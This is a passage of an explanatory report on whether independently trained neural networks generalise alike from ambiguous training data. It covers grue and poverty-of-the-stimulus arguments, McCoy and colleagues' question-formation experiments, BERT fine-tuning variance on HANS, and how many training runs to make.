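# Do Independently Trained Models Generalise Alike from Limited Feedback?

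## What training data settle and what they leave open

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's answers match the examples. These can be labelled photographs, worked answers to copy, or people's choices between two answers. Such choices are used to train reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. The set of examples is finite, and people use the model on inputs outside it. The model's generalisation is how it behaves on those inputs.

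A finite set of examples fits more than one rule unless it covers every possible input. Two developers could therefore train the same kind of model on the same data, both reach perfect scores, and end up with models that behave differently on the next input. The models could also behave identically, because something besides the data led both to the same rule. Which of these happens is an empirical question that bears on how much control trainers have. If the examples leave a behaviour open, the trainers did not choose it by choosing the examples.

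### A case small enough to count

Suppose every object is either red or blue, and either square or round. The training set holds many red squares, all with the label "yes", and many blue circles, all with the label "no". It holds no red circles and no blue squares. Four rules match it perfectly:

| Rule | Red square (in training) | Blue circle (in training) | Red circle (new) | Blue square (new) |
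| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | yes | no | yes | no |
| square | yes | no | no | yes |
| red or square | yes | no | yes | yes |
| red and square | yes | no | no | no |

More examples of the same kind do not help to choose between the four rules. All four would still fit the data after another million red squares and blue circles, but a single labelled red circle would rule out two of them.

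The same count works for any number of yes/no features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ distinct inputs, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. Labels on $m$ distinct inputs fix $m$ of those assignments, so $2^{2^n - m}$ rules fit the labels. For the coloured shapes, $n$ and $m$ are both 2, so four rules fit. With ten features and 1,000 distinct labelled inputs, only 24 of the 1,024 possible inputs are unlabelled, but $2^{24}$ rules, about 16.8 million, still fit. With twenty features and 1,000 distinct labelled inputs, the number of fitting rules has about 315,000 digits.

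For any input outside the training set, exactly half of the rules that fit the training data give yes and half give no. If a procedure picked one of these rules uniformly at random, two models it produced independently would agree on a given new input half the time. In the ten-feature case, they would agree on all 24 unlabelled inputs with a probability of about 1 in 16.8 million.

The count of 16.8 million rules is only a baseline, because most of them are arbitrary lists of answers and no training method in use treats them all alike. If separately trained models agree on new inputs more often than coin-flipping would predict, the labels alone cannot explain the agreement. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about real networks, where infinitely many functions match the training data but differ on other inputs.

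### Runs, seeds and inductive bias

A run is one complete training of a model, from its starting weights, which are usually random, to its final weights. The training procedure computes the loss (a measure of how far the model's answers are from the right ones) on a small batch of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer who changes only the seed gets an independent run on the same data. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, identify hardware as another arbitrary influence, so repeating a seed on a different machine may not reproduce the model exactly.

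Inductive bias is whatever makes a model favour one rule over another when both fit the training data. It can come from the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the optimiser (the formula for updating the weights), the way the software splits text into pieces, or earlier training. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, a long round of training on broad data, and then adapt the model with a shorter round called fine-tuning. A model that learned to attend to colour in pretraining might settle on "red" in fine-tuning, even though "square" fits the new examples just as well.

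If the bias towards colour is strong, every run learns "red" whatever its seed, even though the data never required it. If the biases towards colour and shape are nearly equal, small chance differences early in a run may decide the outcome, and the runs split. Path dependence is the degree to which such differences change how the final model generalises. UK AISI states that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise. It lists as an open problem how much of this is due to the random starting weights.

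An average score can hide the fact that runs learned different rules. If 50 of 100 runs learn "red" and the other 50 learn "square", each run scores near 0% or near 100% on blue squares, but the mean is about 50%, the same as if all 100 runs had guessed. Scores that fall into two separate groups like this are called bimodal.

### Which tests can tell the rules apart

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random portion of the examples that they set aside before training. This is an in-distribution test because its inputs come from the same source as the training data. In the coloured shapes example, the held-out data are also red squares and blue circles, so all four rules score 100%.

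An out-of-distribution test, which takes its inputs from a different source, may not tell the rules apart either. Red squares photographed at dusk may be out-of-distribution, but all four rules still give yes. The developer needs a separating test, made of inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. Here the test must include both red circles and blue squares, since blue squares alone don't distinguish "square" from "red or square".

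Suppose a hundred runs all answer yes to blue squares and no to red circles because they have all learned "square". If the trainers meant "red", all hundred are wrong. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that they are right. Checking that requires comparing their answers with what the trainers intended. Disagreement does reveal an error when an input has a single right answer, because at least one run must have it wrong.

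### What "converge" can mean

Researchers use "converge" in three senses. A single run converges when its loss stops falling, and every run on the coloured shapes can do this, whichever of the four rules it ends with. Several runs converge in behaviour when they give the same outputs on the same inputs, including new ones. They converge internally when their weights, or the intermediate quantities they compute, are alike.

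Two networks can behave identically even when their weights look nothing alike. If a layer has ten units, they can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and as long as each unit keeps its connections, the network's outputs stay the same. Two networks might also compute colour and shape in nearly the same way but produce different outputs because the last layer uses colour in one and shape in the other. Whether independently trained models generalise alike is a question about their outputs, so in this report "agreement between runs" means agreement between outputs.

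### Grue, and how children form questions

The problem is older than machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it using an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before some chosen future date *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but predict different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*.

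Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if first observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so which word looks contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that we may project onto new cases and predicates that we may not. Goodman proposed to draw this distinction by entrenchment, meaning a predicate's record of use in past predictions, which is long for "green" and nonexistent for "grue". The deciding factor is then the learner's history, which is also one source of inductive bias. Goodman wanted to know what justifies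 choosing "green", whereas experiments on trained models test only which choice a learner makes and whether another learner makes the same one.

In linguistics, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from the same gap between data and rule. Pearl sets it out in four steps in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*. Children have certain data about their language. Those data are compatible with more than one hypothesis about its grammar. Children arrive at the correct hypothesis anyway. Therefore they bring some prior knowledge or ability to the task.

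Noam Chomsky's best-known example concerns yes/no questions. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child could explain this by a rule that moves the first "is" to the front, or by one that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", and moving the main one gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?" According to Dupre's *Innateness and Language*, Chomsky held that a person may go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right, and that children still never make the mistake of moving the first "is". Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, report that linguists widely endorse the argument and that philosophers have resisted it.

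Empiricists, who explain language learning by general-purpose abilities, have disputed the claim about the data. Pullum and Scholz searched records of speech to children and found sentences such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", which count against the first-verb rule. Legate and Yang replied that such sentences make up about 0.05% of the records, so a child could easily miss them. Lasnik and Lidz added that even these sentences fit a looser rule, which is to move any auxiliary verb (such as "is" or "was").

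Dupre also describes a different empiricist reply, that data can favour one fitting rule over another. Xu and Tenenbaum modelled a child who hears the new word "fep" only in the presence of dalmatians. Both "dog" and "dalmatian" fit. But if "fep" meant dog, and one dog in fifty were a dalmatian, three dalmatians in a row would turn up by chance once in 125,000 times. So a learner who assumes that the examples are a random sample has good reason to prefer "dalmatian". Simply counting the rules that fit misses this difference between them. However, the learner still has to supply the assumption about sampling, and for the coloured shapes it would be false, because the designer left out the red circles and blue squares on purpose.

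Hardly anyone in this dispute now defends a blank slate. The disagreement is about what kind of bias children have, and in particular whether it is specific to language. Pearl adds that "prior" does not mean "innate", since a child may have acquired the helpful knowledge from earlier experience, much as a language model acquires biases in pretraining. She also makes a point about order that carries over to trained models. It is surprising that children all end up with the same grammar only if someone has already shown that their input permits several. Likewise, agreement between runs is informative about inductive bias only on inputs that the training data leave open. (Whether human learners really do agree when their input is sparse is something experimenters can test directly.)

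### Underspecification in machine learning

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same network fifty times. They call a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The journal version (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. Underspecification in this sense requires equally good scores rather than the perfect fit in the coloured-shapes example. This suits real models because they seldom fit everything. Data or human feedback can also be called underspecified when several rules fit them equally well but differ on other inputs.

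Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the duration $D$ of an infection. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine little beyond that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.5$ per day with $D$ = 3⅓ days both give growth of 0.2 per day, and the early curves are almost the same. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 9% at the peak of the second.

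For the experiment on images, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On held-out ImageNet photographs they scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points, so by the usual standard a developer would have called them interchangeable. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the spread in accuracy between runs was 2.4 percentage points, against 0.1 on the clean ones. A developer could not simply pick out the networks that handle corrupted images well, because, as D'Amour and Heller note, a network's performance on one kind of corruption may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

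The team also compared the networks' answers picture by picture. Two networks gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though their overall scores were almost equal. (Two networks that are each wrong on 24% of pictures can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 48% of them, so equal scores are weak evidence of agreement.) On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the networks disagreed on 51%. Some of that rise occurs because such networks err far more often on ObjectNet and so have more wrong answers to differ over.

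Pretraining on far more data did not remove the effect. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern for a larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, when they varied only the fine-tuning seed. Networks that grade photographs of the retina also varied more from seed to seed on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than one would expect from the standard test.

These experiments show that networks with equal scores can behave differently. They show much less about which rules the networks learned, because nobody had written down beforehand which rules were consistent with the photographs. A network that fails on pixelated pictures may be relying on fine texture or on something else, and its score does not show which.

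## Designing training data that allow two rules and a test that tells them apart

To find out which rule a network has learned, an experimenter has to write down the candidate rules before training it. The experimenter usually chooses two rules for the same task, trains many networks only on examples where both rules give the same answer, and then tests them on examples where the answers differ. For language, the standard task is forming English yes/no questions, which Chomsky used in his argument about how children learn grammar.

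### One training sentence and one test sentence

The two candidate rules are those from Chomsky's example, extended to other auxiliaries such as "can", "will" and "does". The hierarchical rule, which depends on how the words group into clauses, moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules can give different results when the sentence contains a relative clause, which describes a noun, as "who will sleep" does in "the newt who will sleep".

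In the training sentence "The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep", "can" is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause, "the newt can confuse my yak". Both rules therefore produce "Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep?"

The relative clause can instead attach to the subject, as in "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak." The first auxiliary is now "will", so the linear rule gives "Will the newt who sleep can confuse my yak?" The main clause's auxiliary is still "can", so the hierarchical rule gives "Can the newt who will sleep confuse my yak?" The test uses questions made from sentences of this type to tell the two rules apart.

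*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) pairs the question task with a copying task, in which the network repeats the sentence unchanged. A marker word at the end of each input indicates which task to do.

| Sentence type | Copying | Forming a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No relative clause | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object | training | training |
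| Relative clause on the subject | training | separating test only |

Without the copying task, the training data would contain no sentences whose subject has a relative clause. The networks could then reasonably treat such sentences as impossible, and their answers on the separating test would be hard to interpret.

The training questions also have to exclude simpler rules. Sentences with a relative clause on the object rule out "move the last auxiliary". Phrases such as "by the zebra" after the subject make the auxiliary come later in the sentence, so "move the third word" fails too.

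### A second task: tense reinflection

A network might favour the main clause's auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, such as which word pairs are common in the training sentences. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, therefore added tense reinflection, in which the network turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense.

English past-tense verbs like "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so a network converting a sentence to the present tense has to choose between "swims" and "swim". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. For "my yak swam", both rules give "my yak swims". For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", because the subject is "zebra", and the linear rule gives "swim", because the most recent noun is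 "yaks". The training data contain only sentences like the first, where both rules give the same answer. A network with a general bias towards hierarchical rules should follow them in both tasks.

### The 2018 experiment: six kinds of network

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. In these experiments, one such network (the encoder) reads the input, and another (the decoder) starts from the encoder's final state and produces the output word by word. McCoy and colleagues used three update formulas: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory unit (LSTM). They tried each with and without attention, which also gives the decoder access to the encoder's earlier states.

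The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 66 words, in two versions. One version used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which go with any subject. The other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which must agree with the subject. Each kind of network was trained 100 times on each version, from different random starting weights, for 1,200 runs in all, with 120,000 training sentences.

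Five of the six kinds of network got more than 94% of the in-distribution outputs exactly right. On the separating test, McCoy and colleagues looked at the first word of each question, which shows which auxiliary the network moved. GRUs without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time. Most LSTM runs did the same, but one LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary almost every time. Training only that one would have led to the opposite conclusion about LSTMs.

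Only the GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary, and even their scores varied considerably from run to run. The SRNs showed little preference for either auxiliary and often began with one that was not in the sentence. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) sums up the experiment by noting that some kinds of network made the same generalisation in every run, while others strongly preferred one rule in some runs and the other rule in others.

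### The 2020 follow-up: sequences against trees

In the follow-up, McCoy and colleagues split attention into two types. With location-based attention, the decoder picks a position in the input regardless of which word is there, whereas with content-based attention the choice depends on the word. They also tested networks designed with grammar in mind. The ordered-neurons LSTM processes words in sequence, but a constraint on its updates should lead it to build a grammatical tree by itself. The tree network receives the correct tree for each sentence. Its encoder follows the tree, combining neighbouring parts two at a time until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence, and its decoder reverses the process.

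The table gives medians over 100 runs. The first column of figures shows the share of question-task outputs that were exactly right on in-distribution examples. The other two show the share of items in the separating test on which the network's choice matched the hierarchical rule.

| Network | In-distribution test | Questions: main auxiliary first | Tense: verb agrees with subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
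| SRN, no attention | 0% | not meaningful | not meaningful |
| SRN, location-based | 93% | 43% | 0% |
| SRN, content-based | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 88% | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based | 77% | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, location-based | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 93% | 5% | 5% |
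| Tree network | 96% | 99% | 94% |

A median only partly shows how many runs took each rule. For the GRU without attention, it means that at least half of the 100 runs put the main auxiliary first in about 1% of questions or fewer. For the SRN with content-based attention, the median was 64%, but individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%. These runs differed only in their seed, yet some mostly followed the linear rule and others mostly the hierarchical one.

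The sequential networks that could do tense reinflection agreed with one another far more on this task than on questions. In every kind, including the two that had leaned towards the hierarchical rule for questions, at least half the runs chose the correct verb about 5% of the time or less.

Only the tree network followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. When McCoy and colleagues retrained it with incorrect trees, in which every phrase branches to the right, its scores fell to 5% on questions and 7% on tense. A sequential GRU given the correct tree as brackets in the text reached 35% on questions and 0% on tense. The network apparently needs both the correct tree and a computation that follows it. That is a lot of help, particularly since the tree network received the trees of both the input and output sentences.

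Details with no obvious connection to grammar also mattered. A GRU keeps the numbers in its hidden state between −1 and 1, but part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. McCoy and colleagues found that imposing a limit on the LSTM with location-based attention raised its median on questions from 5% to 43%, while removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%. One possible reason is that unbounded numbers make it easier to count words, which favours a rule based on position.

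### Artificial or natural sentences

With an artificial grammar, the experimenter can guarantee that no training question favours either rule. Natural text may contain questions that do, as the dispute over what children hear has shown. However, results from an artificial grammar may depend on its arbitrary settings.

In the Stanford student project *Hierarchy or Heuristic?*, Papadimitriou rebuilt the 2018 experiment but could not reproduce its ranking. LSTMs with attention did consistently better than GRUs with attention. The LSTMs' score on the separating test ranged from about 50% to almost perfect, depending on how often the grammar produced each type of relative clause. Papadimitriou made only five runs per setting, so the project is weak evidence about the spread between runs. But it suggests that "LSTMs prefer the linear rule" describes only LSTMs trained on one particular mixture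 of sentences.

Natural data avoid this problem but give the experimenter less control over their content. The networks in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) learned from speech addressed to children, and they followed word order and particular words rather than the hierarchical rule. Runs can also differ after training on natural data. Nobody had designed the training set in *BERTs of a feather* to exclude particular cases, yet the runs differed widely on HANS, a separating test for judging whether one sentence implies another. Researchers have nevertheless kept using the question task, for instance in Mueller and Linzen (2023) on pretraining and in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

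### Scoring the first word or the whole question

Scoring only the first word of each question shows which auxiliary rule a network learned more clearly than scoring the whole question. In 2018, even the best kind of network got only about 13% of the separating questions exactly right. Networks repeated words, dropped words or replaced one noun with another, and none of these errors shows which rule they had learned. In the 2020 experiments, most kinds of network began over 98% of their outputs with one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence, so a low score for the main auxiliary can be read as use of the first auxiliary.

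A high score is harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues analysed the outputs of the GRUs with attention, which had looked most hierarchical. Forming a question takes two steps: putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting it from its original position.

| What the network did | Share of all outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Main auxiliary in front, main auxiliary deleted (hierarchical rule) | 3% |
| First auxiliary in front, first auxiliary deleted (linear rule) | 7% |
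| Main auxiliary in front, nothing deleted | 21% |
| Main auxiliary in front, first auxiliary deleted | 24% |
| Other combinations of the two steps | about 10% |
| Not classifiable in this way | 35% |

More outputs fully followed the linear rule than the hierarchical rule. Children learning English also make the error of deleting neither auxiliary ("Could his newt who can giggle could swim?"), which is compatible with the hierarchical rule. The most common pattern, which puts one auxiliary in front and deletes the other, fits neither rule, and Crain and Nakayama never observed it in their study of children. By contrast, the 2020 tree network got 69% of whole questions right, while every other kind of network stayed close to 0%. The tree network's first-word score is therefore much better evidence for the hierarchical rule than the GRU's.

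### Adding examples that decide between the rules

The rule a network learns reveals its inductive bias when every training question fits both rules. If the experimenter adds examples that fit only one rule, the experiment instead measures whether the network can learn each rule when the data require it.

To check their main result, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the tree network follows the hierarchical rule only because its structure allows no other. They made four new training sets, two per task, each including examples that fit only one of the rules, and trained 100 sequential GRUs and 100 tree networks on each set. Both kinds of network reached 100% first-word accuracy on questions, whichever rule the examples supported. On tense, the sequential networks reached 91% and the tree networks 99%, again for both rules. The preferences in the main experiment were therefore biases that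 suitable data could override.

An experimenter could also add such examples gradually and record how many it takes before every run adopts the intended rule, which would measure how strong a bias is. Fully ambiguous data may not reveal this, because a weak bias and a strong one could both lead all 100 runs to the same rule. The drawback is that once the training set contains even one decisive example, a run that follows the other rule makes an error on its own training data, so the data no longer leave the choice open.

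### How the design fails, and how to notice

The simplest failure is a network that cannot do the task at all, because its score on the separating test then means little. McCoy and colleagues built one such network from a sequential encoder and a tree-based decoder. Its median score on the ordinary in-distribution test was 0%, mostly because it confused words of the same part of speech. Yet its median on the separating test for questions was 90%, which on its own would suggest that the network had learned the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues disregarded any kind of network that scored below 50% on the in-distribution test.

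The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network cannot identify the main auxiliary when it only prefers to move the first one. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final state. The classifiers did well for both LSTMs and for the GRU without attention, so most of the networks that moved the wrong auxiliary had encoded which one was right.

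Another failure occurs when a third rule fits the training data. This often shows up as a difference in performance between test sentences that each listed rule treats alike. For example, the hierarchical rule works the same way for "The girl who might visit will love those cats" and "The cats that can swim will play". Papadimitriou scored these two types separately and found that networks trained mostly on short relative clauses did very well on the first but consistently worse than chance on the second. Neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one fits that pattern. Papadimitriou suggests that the networks had learned some trick for skipping short relative clauses.

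A model that gets the separating test wrong may have failed to learn the training examples rather than learned a third rule. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represents attempts by people and AI models to infer a rule from examples as short programs. To separate the two cases, it counts a program as an "alternative rule" only if it reproduces every training output but fails the test. It estimates that 22.6% of attempts reproduced at least one training output, but only 1.7% were alternative rules.

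Cues in the training data, such as agreement, can also reveal the correct answer. In the version of the grammar with "do" and "does", a network can turn "The walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle" into a question by starting with "do" because it agrees with "walruses", without having found the main clause. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept only test sentences in which both auxiliaries agree with the subject, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak".

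The filter removes the cue from the test but not from training. All six kinds of network chose the main auxiliary significantly more often after training on the version with agreement. Agreement belongs in the training data if the aim is to learn how a network generalises from English-like data, but not if the aim is to isolate the network's own bias. The copying task can also affect the outcome. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that none of 50 transformer runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the copying sentences had no relative clauses attached to the subject.

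One of the 2020 experiments contained a subtler misleading cue. McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs on both tasks at once, with decisive examples for only one, to see whether evidence for hierarchy in one task would carry over to the other. At first it barely did, with medians of 9% on questions and 17% on tense. When they rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries, the median rose to 99% on tense but fell to 1% on questions. This one-sided result led them to re-examine the data, and they found that the question task's training set happened to include copied sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", which show the agreement pattern that the tense test measured. They concluded that the transfer was probably spurious. The direct way to test such a suspicion is to remove the cue and train again.

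Finally, the experimenter may test only the rules he thought of. First-word scoring makes this more likely, because it assigns nearly every output to one of two rules, whatever the rest of the sentence looks like. Papadimitriou found the problem by reading the outputs. Given "The girl who might visit will love these cats", the networks consistently produced "Will the girl love these cats who might visit". The first word is right, but the relative clause has moved from the girl to the cats. Papadimitriou then wrote a check that required every word to stay in the part of the sentence where it belonged, either the subject or the predicate. Networks with first-word scores between 71% and almost 100% scored under 1% on this check.

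Reading outputs can reveal an unlisted rule only if the test contains sentences where that rule changes the output. The 2018 grammar never produces one relative clause inside another, so a network whose rule worked for single relative clauses but failed on nested ones would have scored 100% on McCoy and colleagues' separating test, both on the first word and on the whole question.

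## Repeating the training: what to vary and how many runs to make

A single run on ambiguous data shows one rule that the training procedure can produce, but not whether it would produce that rule again. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, a particular trained model, from the procedure that made it. Claims such as "this architecture prefers the linear rule" are about the procedure, so testing them takes repeated runs. The experimenter must also choose what to vary between runs, and that choice limits what the results can show.

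### What can differ between runs

| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the runs generalise differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | Examples and their order | The starting point can decide between rules |
| Order of examples | Initial weights, set of examples | The order can decide between rules |
| Sample of data | Source of the data, procedure | The rule may depend on which examples the trainers happened to collect |
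| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained model, all data | The fine-tuning data do not settle the rule, even for this one pretrained model |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, all data | Pretraining and fine-tuning together do not settle the rule |

Most experimenters change the initial weights and the order of examples together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested them separately for a language model with 300 million weights, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the variances from the two sources added, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either change alone appears to produce nearly the whole spread. An experimenter who varies only the initial weights and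 sees a large spread therefore can't attribute it to the initial weights in particular, since shuffling the data might have produced the same spread.

The spread between runs also depends on the measure. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model differed greatly in benchmark accuracy, even with the data order fixed, but their average success at predicting text was relatively stable.

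Drawing a fresh sample of data for each run tests whether another team, collecting feedback in the same way, would have ended up with a similar model. To find out how far a given set of feedback determines the way a model generalises, the experimenter has to keep that set fixed. Otherwise, two runs could disagree because they had different evidence. For example, if the source of the coloured shapes contains an occasional red circle, one sample may include it and another may not.

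### A hundred fine-tunings of one model

The best-known experiment on the fine-tuning seed comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by McCoy, Min and Linzen. They started with BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia and released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me."

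Every run began with the same pretrained BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a single layer that converts 768 numbers from BERT into scores for the three labels. The classifier has about 2,300 of the model's roughly 110 million weights.

On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, but every run also failed to recognise that "Clearly, yes" implies "Obviously, the answer is yes."

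For the out-of-distribution test, they used HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to detect three shortcuts that models might learn from MNLI.

| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" whenever | Example where that is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | every word of the second sentence occurs in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." |
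| Subsequence | the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." |

HANS tests each shortcut with sentence pairs where "entailment" is right and pairs where it is wrong. A model that always uses the shortcut scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Guessing gives 50% on both, because HANS counts "contradiction" and "neither" as one answer. A score far below 50% on the second group is therefore evidence that the model is using the shortcut rather than guessing.

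The runs varied most on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Their scores on this group ranged from 5% to 55%, and the five types of sentence in it behaved quite differently:

| Type of pair (correct answer: not entailment) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped: "The doctor visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0% | 66% | 19% |
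| Prepositional phrase: "The tourist by the manager saw the artists." → "The artists saw the manager." | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause in the first sentence: "The actors saw the author who the judge advised." → "The author saw the judge." | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction: "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge." → "The athlete saw the judge." | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive: "The student was stopped by the doctor." → "The student stopped the doctor." | 0% | 4% | 1% |

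At least one run accepted every swapped sentence as implied by the original, while another correctly rejected 66.2% of them. Their MNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Even the best runs scored only modestly above chance, so none had reliably learned the rule being tested.

Every run scored between 0% and 4% on the passives where the correct answer is "non-entailment". HANS also contains passives where the answer is "entailment", such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", and every run scored at least 99% on those. All 100 runs answered "entailment" to nearly every passive sentence, whether or not that was correct. Someone who measured only agreement between runs would have counted the passives among the most dependable parts of the model's behaviour. The experiment can't show whether the shared error comes from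 BERT's pretraining, its architecture or the MNLI examples, because all three were the same in every run.

Averages over several types of sentence can also hide disagreement between runs. On the pairs where the constituent shortcut fails, the runs' overall scores ranged only from 3% to 24%. But scores ranged from 14% to 70% on one type of pair in that group, in which, for example, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not imply "The senators ran".

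McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Later work is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by their scores on the overlap pairs, then separately by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, and got essentially the same two groups.

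### One pretrained model is a sample of one

McCoy, Min and Linzen also guessed that the runs would differ more if each began from its own pretraining. Sellam and colleagues made it possible to check this by pretraining BERT 25 times, with different initial weights and a different order of examples each time, and fine-tuning each model five times.

Two models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the fine-tuning seed gave the same answer on 93.6% of held-out MNLI pairs. Agreement was 90.1% when both seeds differed. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the corresponding figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. On both tests, varying only the fine-tuning seed produced about two thirds as much disagreement as varying both seeds.

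The pretraining seed mattered even more for gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on top of each BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between a model's gender associations for these occupations and the actual share of women in them. Accuracy was nearly the same for all pretraining seeds, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from training the classifiers, so Sellam and colleagues averaged five classifiers for each pretraining seed. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, against the 0.05 they would expect if the pretraining seed made no difference. (BERT's own weights stayed fixed while the classifiers trained, which probably gives pretraining more influence than it has in ordinary fine-tuning.)

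Fine-tuning one pretrained model a hundred times can therefore show whether the fine-tuning data determine which rule the model learns, for a developer who will always start from that model. It provides almost no evidence about what would have happened with a different pretraining seed, because it includes only one pretraining run. The same applies to reward models, since developers usually build them from pretrained language models.

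The fine-tuning seed alone can still have a large effect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that with an unlimited supply of test questions, these would fall to 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's spread therefore came from the particular questions in the test, while most of the larger model's came from real differences in quality between runs.

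*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats runs that differ only in the fine-tuning seed as a control condition. If changing only the seed moves a score by two points, a two-point difference between two training recipes is weak evidence that one is better. In that project, the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance used to calculate the usual error bars.

### How many runs to make

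If a training procedure leads to some rule with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability that none of $n$ runs learns it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

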